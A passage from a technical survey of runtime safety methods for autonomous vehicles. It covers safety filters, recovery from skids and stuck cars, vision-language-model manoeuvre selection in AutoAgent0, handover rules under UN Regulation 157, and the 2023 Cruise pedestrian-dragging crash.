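A filter can also prevent every crash by stopping the car and keeping it stopped. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) tested this in 100 simulated parking scenarios. A learned controller proposed routes to four parking spaces, with a weight for each. In half of the scenarios, a wall blocked the routes that the controller initially preferred.

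Jun and Joa compared three filters. One favours paths close to the controller's preferred route. Another filters all four routes separately and chooses the best result. Their own method solves a single problem that rewards any safe path close to one of the highly weighted routes, so the car can change its destination. The table shows how many of the 50 scenarios in each group ended in a parking space.

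| Filter | Wall, 1 s plan | Wall, 2 s plan | No wall, 1 s plan | No wall, 2 s plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred route only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Four routes filtered separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All routes in one problem | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of the filters allowed a collision, so they would all get the same score on safety alone. The new method took about 80 milliseconds per step on a desktop processor, within the 100 milliseconds available. Filtering the routes separately took 237 to 351 milliseconds on average, which exceeds that limit.

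The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the obstacles did not move and the top speed was 3 m/s. The simulated car reached any commanded speed within one 0.1-second step, so it could stop almost instantly and did not face the main difficulty in the 20 m/s example. The method also lacks the 2018 filter's guarantee that a safe plan at one step leaves a safe plan at the next. Jun and Joa leave this guarantee and moving obstacles to future work.

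### REDriver and written traffic rules

Safe driving requires obeying traffic law as well as avoiding collisions. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) is a filter that checks the path planned by Baidu's Apollo against Chinese traffic law. It expresses the law in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always, eventually or within a stated time. For example, a car within 2 m of the stop line at a red light must slow to below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds, unless it is turning right.

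For each rule, REDriver computes a robustness score, which measures how far the plan is from breaking the rule. If the limit is 90 km/h and the highest planned speed is 85 km/h, the score is 5. A score of zero or less counts as a violation. REDriver changes the plan when the score falls below a threshold θ, so a higher threshold makes it more cautious.

In one of the paper's examples of the repair, a car plans to cross a stop line after 8 seconds, just as the light turns red.

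1. REDriver finds the earliest point in the plan at which the score is below the threshold, here 10. This is at 6 seconds, when the car would be 8.15 m from the line and the score is 6.15.
2. It calculates how strongly each variable affects the score. This requires derivatives, so it replaces the abrupt "minimum" and "maximum" in the rules with smooth approximations. The distance to the stop line has the strongest effect, with a gradient of 0.5.
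3. It divides the shortfall by the gradient, (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7, and moves the planned position at 6 seconds back by 7.7 m. The score rises to 13.85. If a change lowered the score instead, REDriver would halve it until the score improved.

The repair doesn't check whether the new plan is physically sensible, because REDriver has no model of the car's motion. In the example, the car would cover 3.3 m between 4 and 6 seconds, then 16.6 m in the next 2 seconds, and still cross the line at 8 seconds. This may cause little trouble in practice, since Apollo keeps making new plans and REDriver keeps repairing them. But the repair gives a much weaker guarantee than the predictive safety filter does.

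Sun and colleagues ran Apollo 100 times at each of three simulated junctions, chosen because Apollo often broke the traffic-light rules there. The table shows how many runs obeyed the rules.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, θ = 0 | REDriver, best θ | REDriver, θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

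The improvement at the first two junctions is large, and much of it came from making the car less hesitant. Apollo often broke the rules there by stopping at a green light when it had room to proceed. At the T-junction, the improvement from 45 to 55 could be due to chance, especially as 55 is the best result from 13 thresholds. Traffic was heavy there, and Apollo's emergency stop command, which has priority over the planned path, sometimes overrode the repairs.

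REDriver performed worse when it was too cautious. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans it changed from 4% to 43% and reduced the number of compliant runs from 96 to 35. Many good plans have a robustness of about 1, so the higher threshold made REDriver change plans that needed no repair.

The checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average. Across the wider set of traffic laws, REDriver enforced seven of 14 rules, meaning that the car obeyed each of the seven in more than half of the runs. The other seven needed features that the simulator did not fully support, such as working fog lights. Sun and colleagues also assume that the sensor data are accurate, so REDriver would approve a plan to drive through a red light if the camera data showed it as green. *AutoAgent0*, a 2026 system that also checks planned paths against rules,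 tries to reduce such errors by first comparing camera and laser data.

### Keeping a fallback available when perception fails

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) deals with perception errors directly by combining a safety filter's planning with an image monitor like SelfOracle. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, executes the first command and then plans again.

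The controller makes two plans at each step. The normal plan uses the neural network's estimate of the vehicle's position. The fallback plan uses only measurements that should survive a perception failure, such as speed from wheel sensors, and must end in a recovery set. This is a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the network, such as an aircraft stopped on a runway. The plans must satisfy three conditions:

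- R_k ⊆ X for every step k of the fallback. R_k contains all the states the vehicle might be in, given disturbances and normal perception errors, and X contains the allowed states.
- R_T+1 ⊆ X_R, so the fallback always ends in the recovery set X_R.
- Both plans begin with the same command.

The normal plan and the fallback share their first command, so the vehicle can still follow the fallback if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step. The normal plan may have to change to allow this. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down on the near side and crossed only once it had found a path that kept a safe landing place within reach. A version that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed had to land on the road.

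The guarantee also requires an alarm no later than the first serious perception error. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm threshold on recorded perception failures, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. If the monitor is to miss 5% of failures, it raises an alarm when the image is more unusual than in roughly the mildest 5% of recorded failures. The chance of a miss, given that perception fails, is at most

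δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of recorded failures, and D measures how much conditions have changed since calibration. The bound holds even for a poor anomaly detector, but a poor detector will cause many false alarms. To limit misses to 5% without being in constant alarm, the monitor needs at least 20 recorded failures. A limit of one in 1,000 needs at least 1,000.

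Sinha and colleagues' main test used a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 m of the runway's centre line. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the weather could worsen during a run. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, as SelfOracle does, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900.

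With a limit of 5% on misses, the aircraft almost never stopped unless there was a perception error. With a limit of 10%, it never left the allowed area, and over 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have failed.

These results are much better than those of the image monitors for cars, but the task was easier. The aircraft could always stop safely, no other traffic was present, and the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather. If the weather on the road differs from the calibration weather, D grows and the guarantee weakens by an amount that is hard to measure. The aircraft also could not resume normal control after an alarm. A 2025 successor, SODA-MPC, applies the same kind of calibration to disagreement within an ensemble and switches to a controller based on reachability analysis.

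### Commands that are safe but defeat the purpose of the trip

A command can pass every collision check and still be wrong, for example if it sends the car past a required stop or into a closed area. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* uses a simple highway simulator to test a filter for such errors. The filter predicts the effect of each command over a horizon of H steps. If the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its route within its fuel budget, the filter rejects the command, and the car slows down and follows its lane.

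In 108 runs with deliberately faulty commands, the filter raised the share of completed missions from 44% to 73%. A Simplex system that checked only driving safety stayed at 44% because its model did not represent the mission. In 36 runs with a learned controller, the success rate rose from 28% to 75%.

A longer horizon should let the filter reject a bad command earlier, but the filter may also reject good commands because distant predictions are less reliable. The results only partly match this expectation.

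| Horizon (steps) | Missions completed, faulty commands | Future problems detected | Good commands rejected, no faults | Missions completed, no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 97% | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 54% | 94% | 2% | 67% |
| 4 | 72% | 86% | 8% | 83% |
| 6 | 73% | 78% | 11% | 67% |
| 8 | 73% | 75% | 2% | 100% |

The study recommends a horizon of 4 steps as the best compromise, but a horizon of 8 performed better overall in its results. With 8 steps, the car completed slightly more of the missions with faults and all of the missions without faults, and the filter rejected a quarter as many good commands. The only advantages of 4 steps were better detection of future problems and very slightly less use of the fallback (5.2 times per run against 5.5).

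Neither choice has firm support, because the test without faults probably had only six runs per horizon, given that its success rates and average numbers of fallback actions are all multiples of one sixth. The difference between 83% and 100% would then be a single run. The 108 runs with faults also have limited variety, since they use only three random seeds and three route layouts.

The fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in its lane, had already started in all 30 of the filter's unsuccessful runs, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of basic driving safety. Nobody had verified that the fallback would be safe in dense traffic, although Simplex requires such verification for a trusted controller.

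### Late and rare intervention

Statistical monitors such as SelfOracle and FusionMonitor may raise an alarm while the car still has plenty of room to stop. A safety filter can wait until the last safe moment to brake, which depends on speed. The table repeats the stopping calculation for three speeds, with the same 6 m/s² braking and 0.1-second step.

| Speed | Last safe distance | Time before impact |
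|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 9.3 m | 0.9 s |
| 20 m/s | 35.3 m | 1.8 s |
| 30 m/s | 78 m | 2.6 s |

FusionMonitor uses the same 3-second horizon at every speed, and at its 5% setting its alarm would be on for about three minutes in every hour of safe driving. A filter with an accurate model, by contrast, would intervene only if the controller had failed to brake by the last safe moment, which should be rare with a competent controller. Heavy snow would not trigger the filter as long as the car kept a safe distance.

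The disadvantage is that late interventions are usually abrupt. The car in the example has to brake at nearly its full rate and risks being hit from behind, whereas after an early alarm it could start by slowing gently, as in DeepGuard's graded responses. A late intervention also leaves no time to correct a wrong assumption about the road.

A filter also cannot protect against a hazard that its model leaves out. Cheng and colleagues point out that engineers find it difficult to specify failures caused by interactions between modules in advance. An image monitor might still raise an alarm in fog that hides a pedestrian. A car could use both by letting the monitor change the filter's assumptions. In heavy rain, for instance, an alarm could reduce the assumed braking deceleration from 6 to 4 m/s², so that the filter acts earlier. A false alarm would then cause only some unnecessary early braking.

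## Recovery after the vehicle has gone wrong

Even with safety filters and backup controllers, some cars will still skid, hit something or get stuck. What recovery has to do then depends on what has gone wrong:

- **Return:** The car is in an unusual state, such as a skid, but has not yet crashed or left the road. Recovery brings it back to a state that its normal controller can handle.
- **Resumption:** The car has collided, left the road or stalled. Recovery gets it driving again.
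- **Repair:** A part of the car's hardware or software has failed. Recovery fixes or replaces it, ideally while the car keeps driving.

Success at one recovery task is little evidence that a controller will succeed at another. For example, a controller that can end a skid may be unable to back away from a wall.

### Regaining control of a skidding car

The path corrections that Guan and Li tested in simulated urban traffic are an example of return. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) study a more violent case, where the tyres have already lost their grip. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to prevent skids, but it was not designed for a car that is already skidding. Rally drivers can control such a car with steering and throttle together. The researchers taught a network this skill by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical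 reward. The network first learned to race a simulated car, which taught it to drift. It then learned to end a skid as quickly as possible.

Their definition of "recovered" is unusually strict. Seven quantities must be within set limits at the same moment:

- the steering angle
- the sideslip angle, between the direction the car points and the direction it travels
- the rate at which the car rotates
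- how fast the sideslip angle is changing
- how fast the rotation rate is changing
- the heading error, relative to the intended path
- the distance from that path

The limits on the rates of change matter because a spinning car can momentarily point straight ahead. One earlier study required only a sideslip angle below 1° for 100 time steps, and another counted an episode as safely completed once the car stopped.

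In simulation, the network recovered from nearly 2.9 times as many of the 294 starting states as a standard path-following controller, which therefore recovered from at most 102. Recovery may be impossible from some of the states, so the highest achievable score is unknown. On a one-tenth-scale car, the network did better than the path follower from all three starting states tested. From one hard state, it recovered half the time, while the path follower never did. The method assumes that the car's motion is known, which is harder to ensure on an icy road than in a laboratory.

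### Why a controller often cannot leave a bad state

A controller trained to imitate good driving is often least able to recover from situations it has caused, because its training recordings rarely show a recovery. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes how the controller's small errors lead it into such situations, where the errors can grow. If the car's deviation grows by 10% at each step, a 1 cm error becomes about 1.2 m after 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even in some simple systems where the expert drives steadily and disturbances naturally die out. The proof covers learned controllers of a simple form, and more complex ones may do better.

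A stopped car can also get stuck without any growing error. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls this the inertia problem. In recordings of human driving, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame. Suppose a recording at 10 frames per second shows a 30-second wait at a red light. A network that never moves off would still match the driver on 299 of the 300 frames.

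*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) attributes a timeout to inertia when the car has stood still for the last 8 seconds before it. A stuck car could start moving again when traffic around it moved, for example when the vehicle ahead pulled away, but on an empty street there was no such cue. In the related copycat problem, a network that receives its recent history learns to repeat its last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes this family of failures as "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

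A standard remedy is DAgger, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) summarises. The learned controller drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, and engineers retrain the controller on those actions. DAgger helps only with the kinds of trouble that occur during training, and it can't help a controller that lacks the necessary action. The driving network in *CRRL* could only drive forwards, so more training would not have let it back away from a wall.

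### How CRRL restarts a stuck car

*CRRL* adds a recovery mechanism to a driving network in the CARLA simulator, then retrains the network to work with it. The network had already learned, through reinforcement learning, to keep to its lane at about 22 km/h. Without the recovery mechanism, it was stalled for 27% to 67% of the time, depending on the road layout.

Recovery starts when the car has a collision, is off the driving lanes, is more than 2 m from the nearest lane point, or has stayed below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 simulation steps. The available commands depend on the car's speed.

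| Speed | Commands |
|---|---|
| Below 1 km/h | Three in reverse (straight, left and right) and three forwards |
| 1 to 5 km/h | Three forwards and one gentle reverse |
| 5 km/h or more | Three forwards, with gentle steering |

The simpler version of the mechanism tries these commands in turn, one per step, and ignores the car's surroundings. This may not work well because, at the lowest speeds, the six throttle settings average only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the software smooths each command towards the previous one. If the software follows the published description exactly, the forward and reverse commands nearly cancel out.

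The more elaborate version chooses the command with the lowest estimated risk. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others, which the researchers fitted to recordings of simulated drives. In one of their examples, reversing near another car has a 72% chance of a collision with the wheel hard left and a 35% chance with the wheel straight, so the car reverses straight. The study calls this model causal. The researchers assumed which events cause which and estimated the probabilities from frequencies in the recordings.

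The same model guided the retraining, which ran for 2,000 episodes. During a recovery, the network received a bonus of up to 0.5 points per step for low-risk commands and 1 point for moving faster than 3 km/h. The penalty for a collision was 20 points. The aim was to teach the network to avoid stalls and to drive on sensibly after reversing.

### What retraining changed

The researchers tested four set-ups on a straight road, a roundabout and a T-junction, with 20 episodes for each combination. The table gives the average reward.

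| Set-up | Straight | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no recovery | 92 | 57 | −48 |
| Original network, commands in turn | −44 | −4 | −67 |
| Retrained network, commands in turn | 51 | 99 | −4 |
| Retrained network, lowest-risk command | 34 | 70 | 32 |

Adding recovery to the original network lowered its reward on every layout, although only the drop on the straight road was statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the network repeating the actions that had stalled the car, so that the mechanism had to start again. Retraining the network made the car travel significantly further on all three layouts with the same simple mechanism. On the straight road, however, the retrained network still earned less reward than the original network without recovery, and the car was stalled for more of the time (40% against 27%).

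These results do not show that the risk estimates were responsible, because the retrained network also had 2,000 extra episodes of practice and experience with the recovery mechanism. A fair test would compare it with a network that had the same practice but no risk estimates.

The retrained network needed no recovery in nine of its 20 roundabout episodes, compared with six of 20 for the original network with the same mechanism and seven of 20 for the retrained network with lowest-risk commands. The study presents the nine episodes as evidence that the retrained network had learned to avoid trouble, but differences this small could easily be chance. The study also reports that reward in those nine episodes was 257% above the baseline, but selecting episodes in which nothing went wrong favours the retrained network. In trouble-free episodes alone, the retrained network with lowest-risk commands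 travelled 59 m on average and the original network 47 m.

The next table covers failed recoveries and collisions for the retrained network with commands in turn.

| Average per episode | Straight | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery attempts | 7.40 | 5.15 | 8.70 |
| Successful attempts | 3.75 | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| Collisions | 3.95 | 5.30 | 2.55 |
| Collisions, original network without recovery | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
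| Distance travelled | 39 m | 48 m | 24 m |

Over the 60 episodes, the mechanism started 425 times and succeeded 115 times (27%), although success only required the car to exceed 5 km/h. The car collided about once every 9 or 10 m, compared with once every 16 to 42 m under the original network without recovery.

Part of that increase may come from how the simulator counts collisions. The original network averaged at most one collision per episode, as would happen if the first collision ended the drive. A car that recovers can collide again, and the simulator may also count repeated contact with one obstacle as several collisions. The researchers attribute most of the increase to the recovery manoeuvres and consider the collision counts too high for safe deployment.

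### How AutoAgent0 finds a way out

*AutoAgent0* uses a vision-language model to choose recovery manoeuvres and leaves the driving network unchanged. It is meant to act before a collision but also handles stuck cars.

1. A separate detector uses camera, laser and radar data to locate road users and obstacles. If the camera and laser data disagree, the vision-language model can examine the image.
2. A rule-based verifier scores the paths that the driving network proposes, and the car follows the best one that passes.
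3. If none passes, the vision-language model chooses from up to 15 manoeuvres, which include braking, waiting, creeping forwards, reversing and bypassing an obstacle.
4. Conventional software turns the choice into exact paths for the verifier to check. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again, with at most three choices per recovery. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

The verifier's score is

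N × D × V × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12.

- N is 0 if the path leads to a predicted collision within a short horizon, and 1 otherwise.
- D is 1 if the path ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the hard shoulder and 0 on a pavement or off the road.
- V is 0 if the path fails a time-to-collision check for a pedestrian, and 1 otherwise.
- T is 1 if the path passes the time-to-collision check for all road users, and 0 otherwise.
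- E measures progress along the route, from 0 to 1.
- L is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane, and 0 otherwise.

A path passes if it scores at least 0.43. A safe stop in the lane makes no progress but scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.58, so it passes. A path with full progress also scores 0.58 if it fails the time-to-collision check for another vehicle but has no predicted collision within the horizon. Because a stopped car can keep passing indefinitely, separate checks start recovery if something keeps blocking it.

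In one simulation, a vehicle blocked the road. Anthropic's Opus 5, the default vision-language model, tried to pass on the right, failed, reversed to make room and got through. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B misjudged the other vehicle's movement and switched between creeping and swerving. Its car had a collision and ran out of time.

### Success rates with and without AutoAgent0

The evaluation used two sets of simulated tests. Fail2Drive pairs 100 routes in CARLA with 100 altered versions that contain unusual hazards, such as animals crossing the road. NavSafe-∞ has 280 dangerous situations with photorealistic images. A drive succeeds if the car completes its task without a collision or another disqualifying infraction.

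| Driving network | Test | Success alone | Success with *AutoAgent0* |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Fail2Drive | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | Fail2Drive | 63.4% | 83.4% |
| BridgeDrive | Fail2Drive | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| LTF | NavSafe-∞ | 27.7% | 60.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | NavSafe-∞ | 21.0% | 52.3% |
| SparseDriveV2 | NavSafe-∞ | 48.8% | 63.6% |

Much of the improvement may come from better perception rather than recovery. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, but for the Fail2Drive tests, *AutoAgent0* adds laser and radar data, a detailed map, BridgeDrive's detector and extra modules trained to find pedestrians and static obstacles. Even with these additions, SparseDriveV2 did slightly worse than BridgeDrive alone. BridgeDrive's own improvement is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of recovery. Its success rate rose from 75.0% to 85.3% on the altered routes but only from 95.0%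 to 95.3% on the ordinary ones.

The researchers also added the parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time. Without recovery manoeuvres, the car brakes when no path passes.

| Parts in use | Success | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| Plus verifier | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| Plus better perception | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Plus recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 14.5 |

Per 100 routes, recovery manoeuvres led to 9.4 more successes and 9.5 more collisions than braking. This is a clear improvement under the benchmark's scoring. But if a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, as in the earlier example, braking would be the better choice. That could change if most of the extra collisions were minor, but the study does not report their severity.

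The choice of manoeuvre also mattered. Choosing at random gave 73.0% success, slightly less than braking. The vision-language model's first choice raised this to 77.0%, and telling the model why the verifier had rejected its choices accounted for most of the remaining gain. Letting the model choose again without that feedback brought almost no benefit.

### Comparison with other runtime methods

The researchers compared *AutoAgent0* with six alternatives on 160 Fail2Drive routes, after setting aside another 40 to calibrate one of the monitors. Every method used SparseDriveV2 and the same detector, and ran once on each route.

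| Method added to SparseDriveV2 | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Braking when the RSS safe distance is too short | 55.6% |
| Predictive control of speed | 48.8% |
| Predictive control of speed and steering | 56.3% |
| Slowing when the network is uncertain | 46.3% |
| AESOP, in which a language model chooses between driving on and stopping | 48.8% |
| AESOP with *AutoAgent0*'s manoeuvres | 61.3% |
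| *AutoAgent0* | 83.8% |

All six alternatives had a lower success rate than the driving network alone, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because they could replace the network's path only with one that had a higher verifier score. Progress accounts for up to 5 of the score's 12 points, so a braking path could easily score lower. In one drive, the RSS monitor issued a braking request for crossing animals, but the network's path scored higher and the car later collided. A real safety filter would override an unsafe command regardless of how much progress the car would lose.

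The comparison also omits collision counts, so a monitor that prevented a crash by stopping the car permanently would score no better than one that allowed the crash. The results do show that a car rarely completes these routes if the monitor only stops it.

### Slow decisions and permanent stops

In a separate timing test, Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and Qwen3.5-9B took 8.9 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 63 m in 4.7 seconds. The simulator paused while the model chose in the Fail2Drive tests, so the results do not show that the method would protect a car during a similar delay on the road. A car that has already stopped safely could wait for the model, but a moving one would need a faster system to brake first.

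*AutoAgent0* sometimes avoided a collision but left the car unable to continue, because no manoeuvre passed the verifier. This was common where there was little room to pass an obstacle. With Qwen3.5-9B, 21 of the 200 Fail2Drive routes reached the time limit of 180 simulated seconds, compared with 19 for SparseDriveV2 alone.

A test on 34 routes shows how the verifier's pass mark trades collisions against stuck cars.

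| Pass mark | Collisions | Timeouts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions, but 12 cars could not finish in time. The pass mark of 0.43 probably did better partly by luck, since a pass mark of 0.40 led to four collisions and 0.45 led to five.

The study also reports that 67% of recoveries succeeded with Opus 5. It counts a recovery as successful if the manoeuvre finishes and five seconds of approved normal driving follow. It excludes events in which no manoeuvre passed the verifier, so a car that brakes and never moves again might not count as a failed recovery. *DUGM-R* (2026), a study of mobile robots, is stricter about what happens afterwards, and counts the return of control as unsuccessful if the robot then collides or runs out of time. The difference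 can matter, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the five-second success rate to 71% but the share of successful routes stayed at 83.4%.

### Repairing a failed component

Repair is closest to what software engineers usually mean by self-healing. *Adaptive Immunity for Software* (Naqvi, Astekin et al., 2021) quotes a definition in which a system isolates a failed component, fixes or replaces it, and returns it to service without noticeable disruption.

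*Auto-Healer* (Suvizi and Venkataramani, 2025) describes a way to recover from faults in the chip that processes camera images. Two copies of a network process the same image, and the hardware compares their results after each small calculation. If the results differ, both copies repeat the calculation from the last saved result. A temporary fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, disappears on the second attempt. If the results still differ, two spare copies take over and supply correct values for any damaged memory. If circuits are broken, the system can only switch to the spares and request maintenance.

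Detection and repair took 40 nanoseconds for temporary faults and 120 for permanent ones. Even in 120 nanoseconds, a car at 30 mph moves less than two thousandths of a millimetre. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the added processing time, though all are below 0.1%. Its detailed results put it at 0.0126% or less, while its summary gives both 0.08% and "less than 0.001%".

The test used artificial faults in LeNet-5, a small network that classified 32×32-pixel images, and did not involve driving. The method also cannot correct a bad decision by a network without faults, because both copies would make the same decision.

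### Harm that the recovery scores leave out

Naqvi and colleagues recommend assessing the risk of a recovery action before using it in a running system. The driving studies provide little information for this. Recovery in *CRRL* may start only after a collision. The simulated sensor recorded the force of each impact, but the results give only the number of collisions, so brushing a wall at 3 km/h counts the same as hitting a pedestrian at 22 km/h.

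Neither driving study reports how many recovery activations were unnecessary. The *CRRL* mechanism starts when the car stays below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 20 steps per second. A car waiting at a red light also meets this condition, so the mechanism might reverse it towards the vehicle behind. In the Fail2Drive tests with SparseDriveV2, *AutoAgent0* started recovery about 20 times per kilometre. Many of these activations may have been necessary on such hazardous routes, but finding out how many would require matching runs with recovery switched off.

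BridgeDrive's success rate on ordinary routes barely changed, which suggests that needless activations rarely made a drive fail. But a sudden stop can endanger other people even if the car completes its route. With *AutoAgent0*, the share of SparseDriveV2's driving on NavSafe-∞ that stayed within comfort limits on acceleration and turning fell from 93% to 76%.

Recovery manoeuvres can also put others at risk. The driving network in *CRRL* has only a front-facing camera, and the version that tries commands one by one will reverse without checking what is behind the car. The vision-language model in *AutoAgent0* also chooses from front-camera images, although the verifier's detector uses laser and radar data as well. With SparseDriveV2, the verifier checks only whether a path ends in a permitted area, so it could approve one that crosses a pavement on the way. After a real collision, staying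 still may be safest because someone may be under or beside the car, but neither study tests for this.

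## Handing over, stopping and pulling over on public roads

In a simulator, an alarm can simply stop the car. On a public road, a stopped car can endanger or delay other people, and someone in the driving seat or a control centre may be able to help. Real vehicles use four main responses:

- **Handover:** The system tells the person in the driving seat to take control.
- **Remote assistance:** The car sends a request to a worker in a control centre, who gives it guidance.
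- **Stop in lane:** The car brakes to a standstill where it is.
- **Pull-over:** The car moves to the edge of the road before it stops.

Both kinds of stop aim for a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term is misleading because the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not one that minimizes it.

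### At least ten seconds for the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for handover in automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can use these systems only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

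| Situation | What the system does |
|---|---|
| An event known in advance, such as a motorway exit | Requests a handover early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing |
| An unexpected event, such as roadworks or bad weather | Requests a handover as soon as it detects the event |
| The driver does not respond | Strengthens the warning within 4 seconds, and starts a minimum risk manoeuvre after 10 seconds at the earliest |
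| A severe failure of the system or vehicle | Requests a handover, and may start the manoeuvre immediately |
| A collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid | Brakes hard or swerves without waiting for the driver |

A minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car must stop in the safest place it can, which may mean changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder. A system that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre stops in its own lane and may not drive faster than 60 km/h. Once stopped, the car may not move again without manual input.

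The system must keep driving safely while it waits for the driver. The table shows how far the car travels if it keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². The last column shows when a stationary obstacle ahead would require emergency action.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Stopping time and distance | Total | Emergency action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 4.2 s, 35 m | 14 s, 201 m | 1.7 s before impact |
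| 130 km/h | 361 m | 9.0 s, 163 m | 19 s, 524 m | 3.6 s before impact |

Most of the monitors in the research above predict failures 1 to 3 seconds ahead. An alarm 3 seconds before a crash comes too late to serve as a handover request, because the driver's minimum time to take over is 10 seconds. The car would have to respond by itself. DeepGuard's strongest response avoids this problem by stopping the car first and handing over afterwards, whereas under No. 157 the driver normally gets a chance to take over first.

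An image monitor could still help with handovers when conditions change slowly. Bad weather is one of the events that require a handover request, and a monitor can detect it without predicting when the controller will fail. But even SelfOracle's stricter setting gave about 2.4 false alarms an hour in normal conditions, and drivers might start to ignore the requests.

No. 157 also covers drivers who have fallen asleep or left the seat. The system must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must request a handover. With the 10-second wait, the car may start its minimum risk manoeuvre 55 seconds after the driver last showed these signs. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 km in that time.

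### Global rules for driverless vehicles

A robotaxi has no driver to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for testing whether vehicles meet them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

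The forum adopted two sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. According to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles. Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, produce a safety case (a documented argument that the system can drive safely), and keep monitoring and reporting on vehicles in use. The international motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

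A safety case for a driverless car has to cover what the car does after a collision, when its sensor data may be misleading. In a 2023 crash in San Francisco, a driverless car's response after the collision went badly wrong.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A filing by Cruise (2024), General Motors' robotaxi company, includes reports from two investigations the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. At about 9:29 pm, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The table gives Exponent's main timings relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her, with some details from Koopman's compilation.

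| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane, and the last chance to avoid her by braking passes |
| −0.41 s | The car's collision checker predicts an imminent collision |
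| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
| 5.8 s | A difference in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph |

The collision checker correctly predicted the collision, but about 0.37 seconds too late for braking to prevent it. The prediction is a rare public example of lead time in a commercial vehicle.

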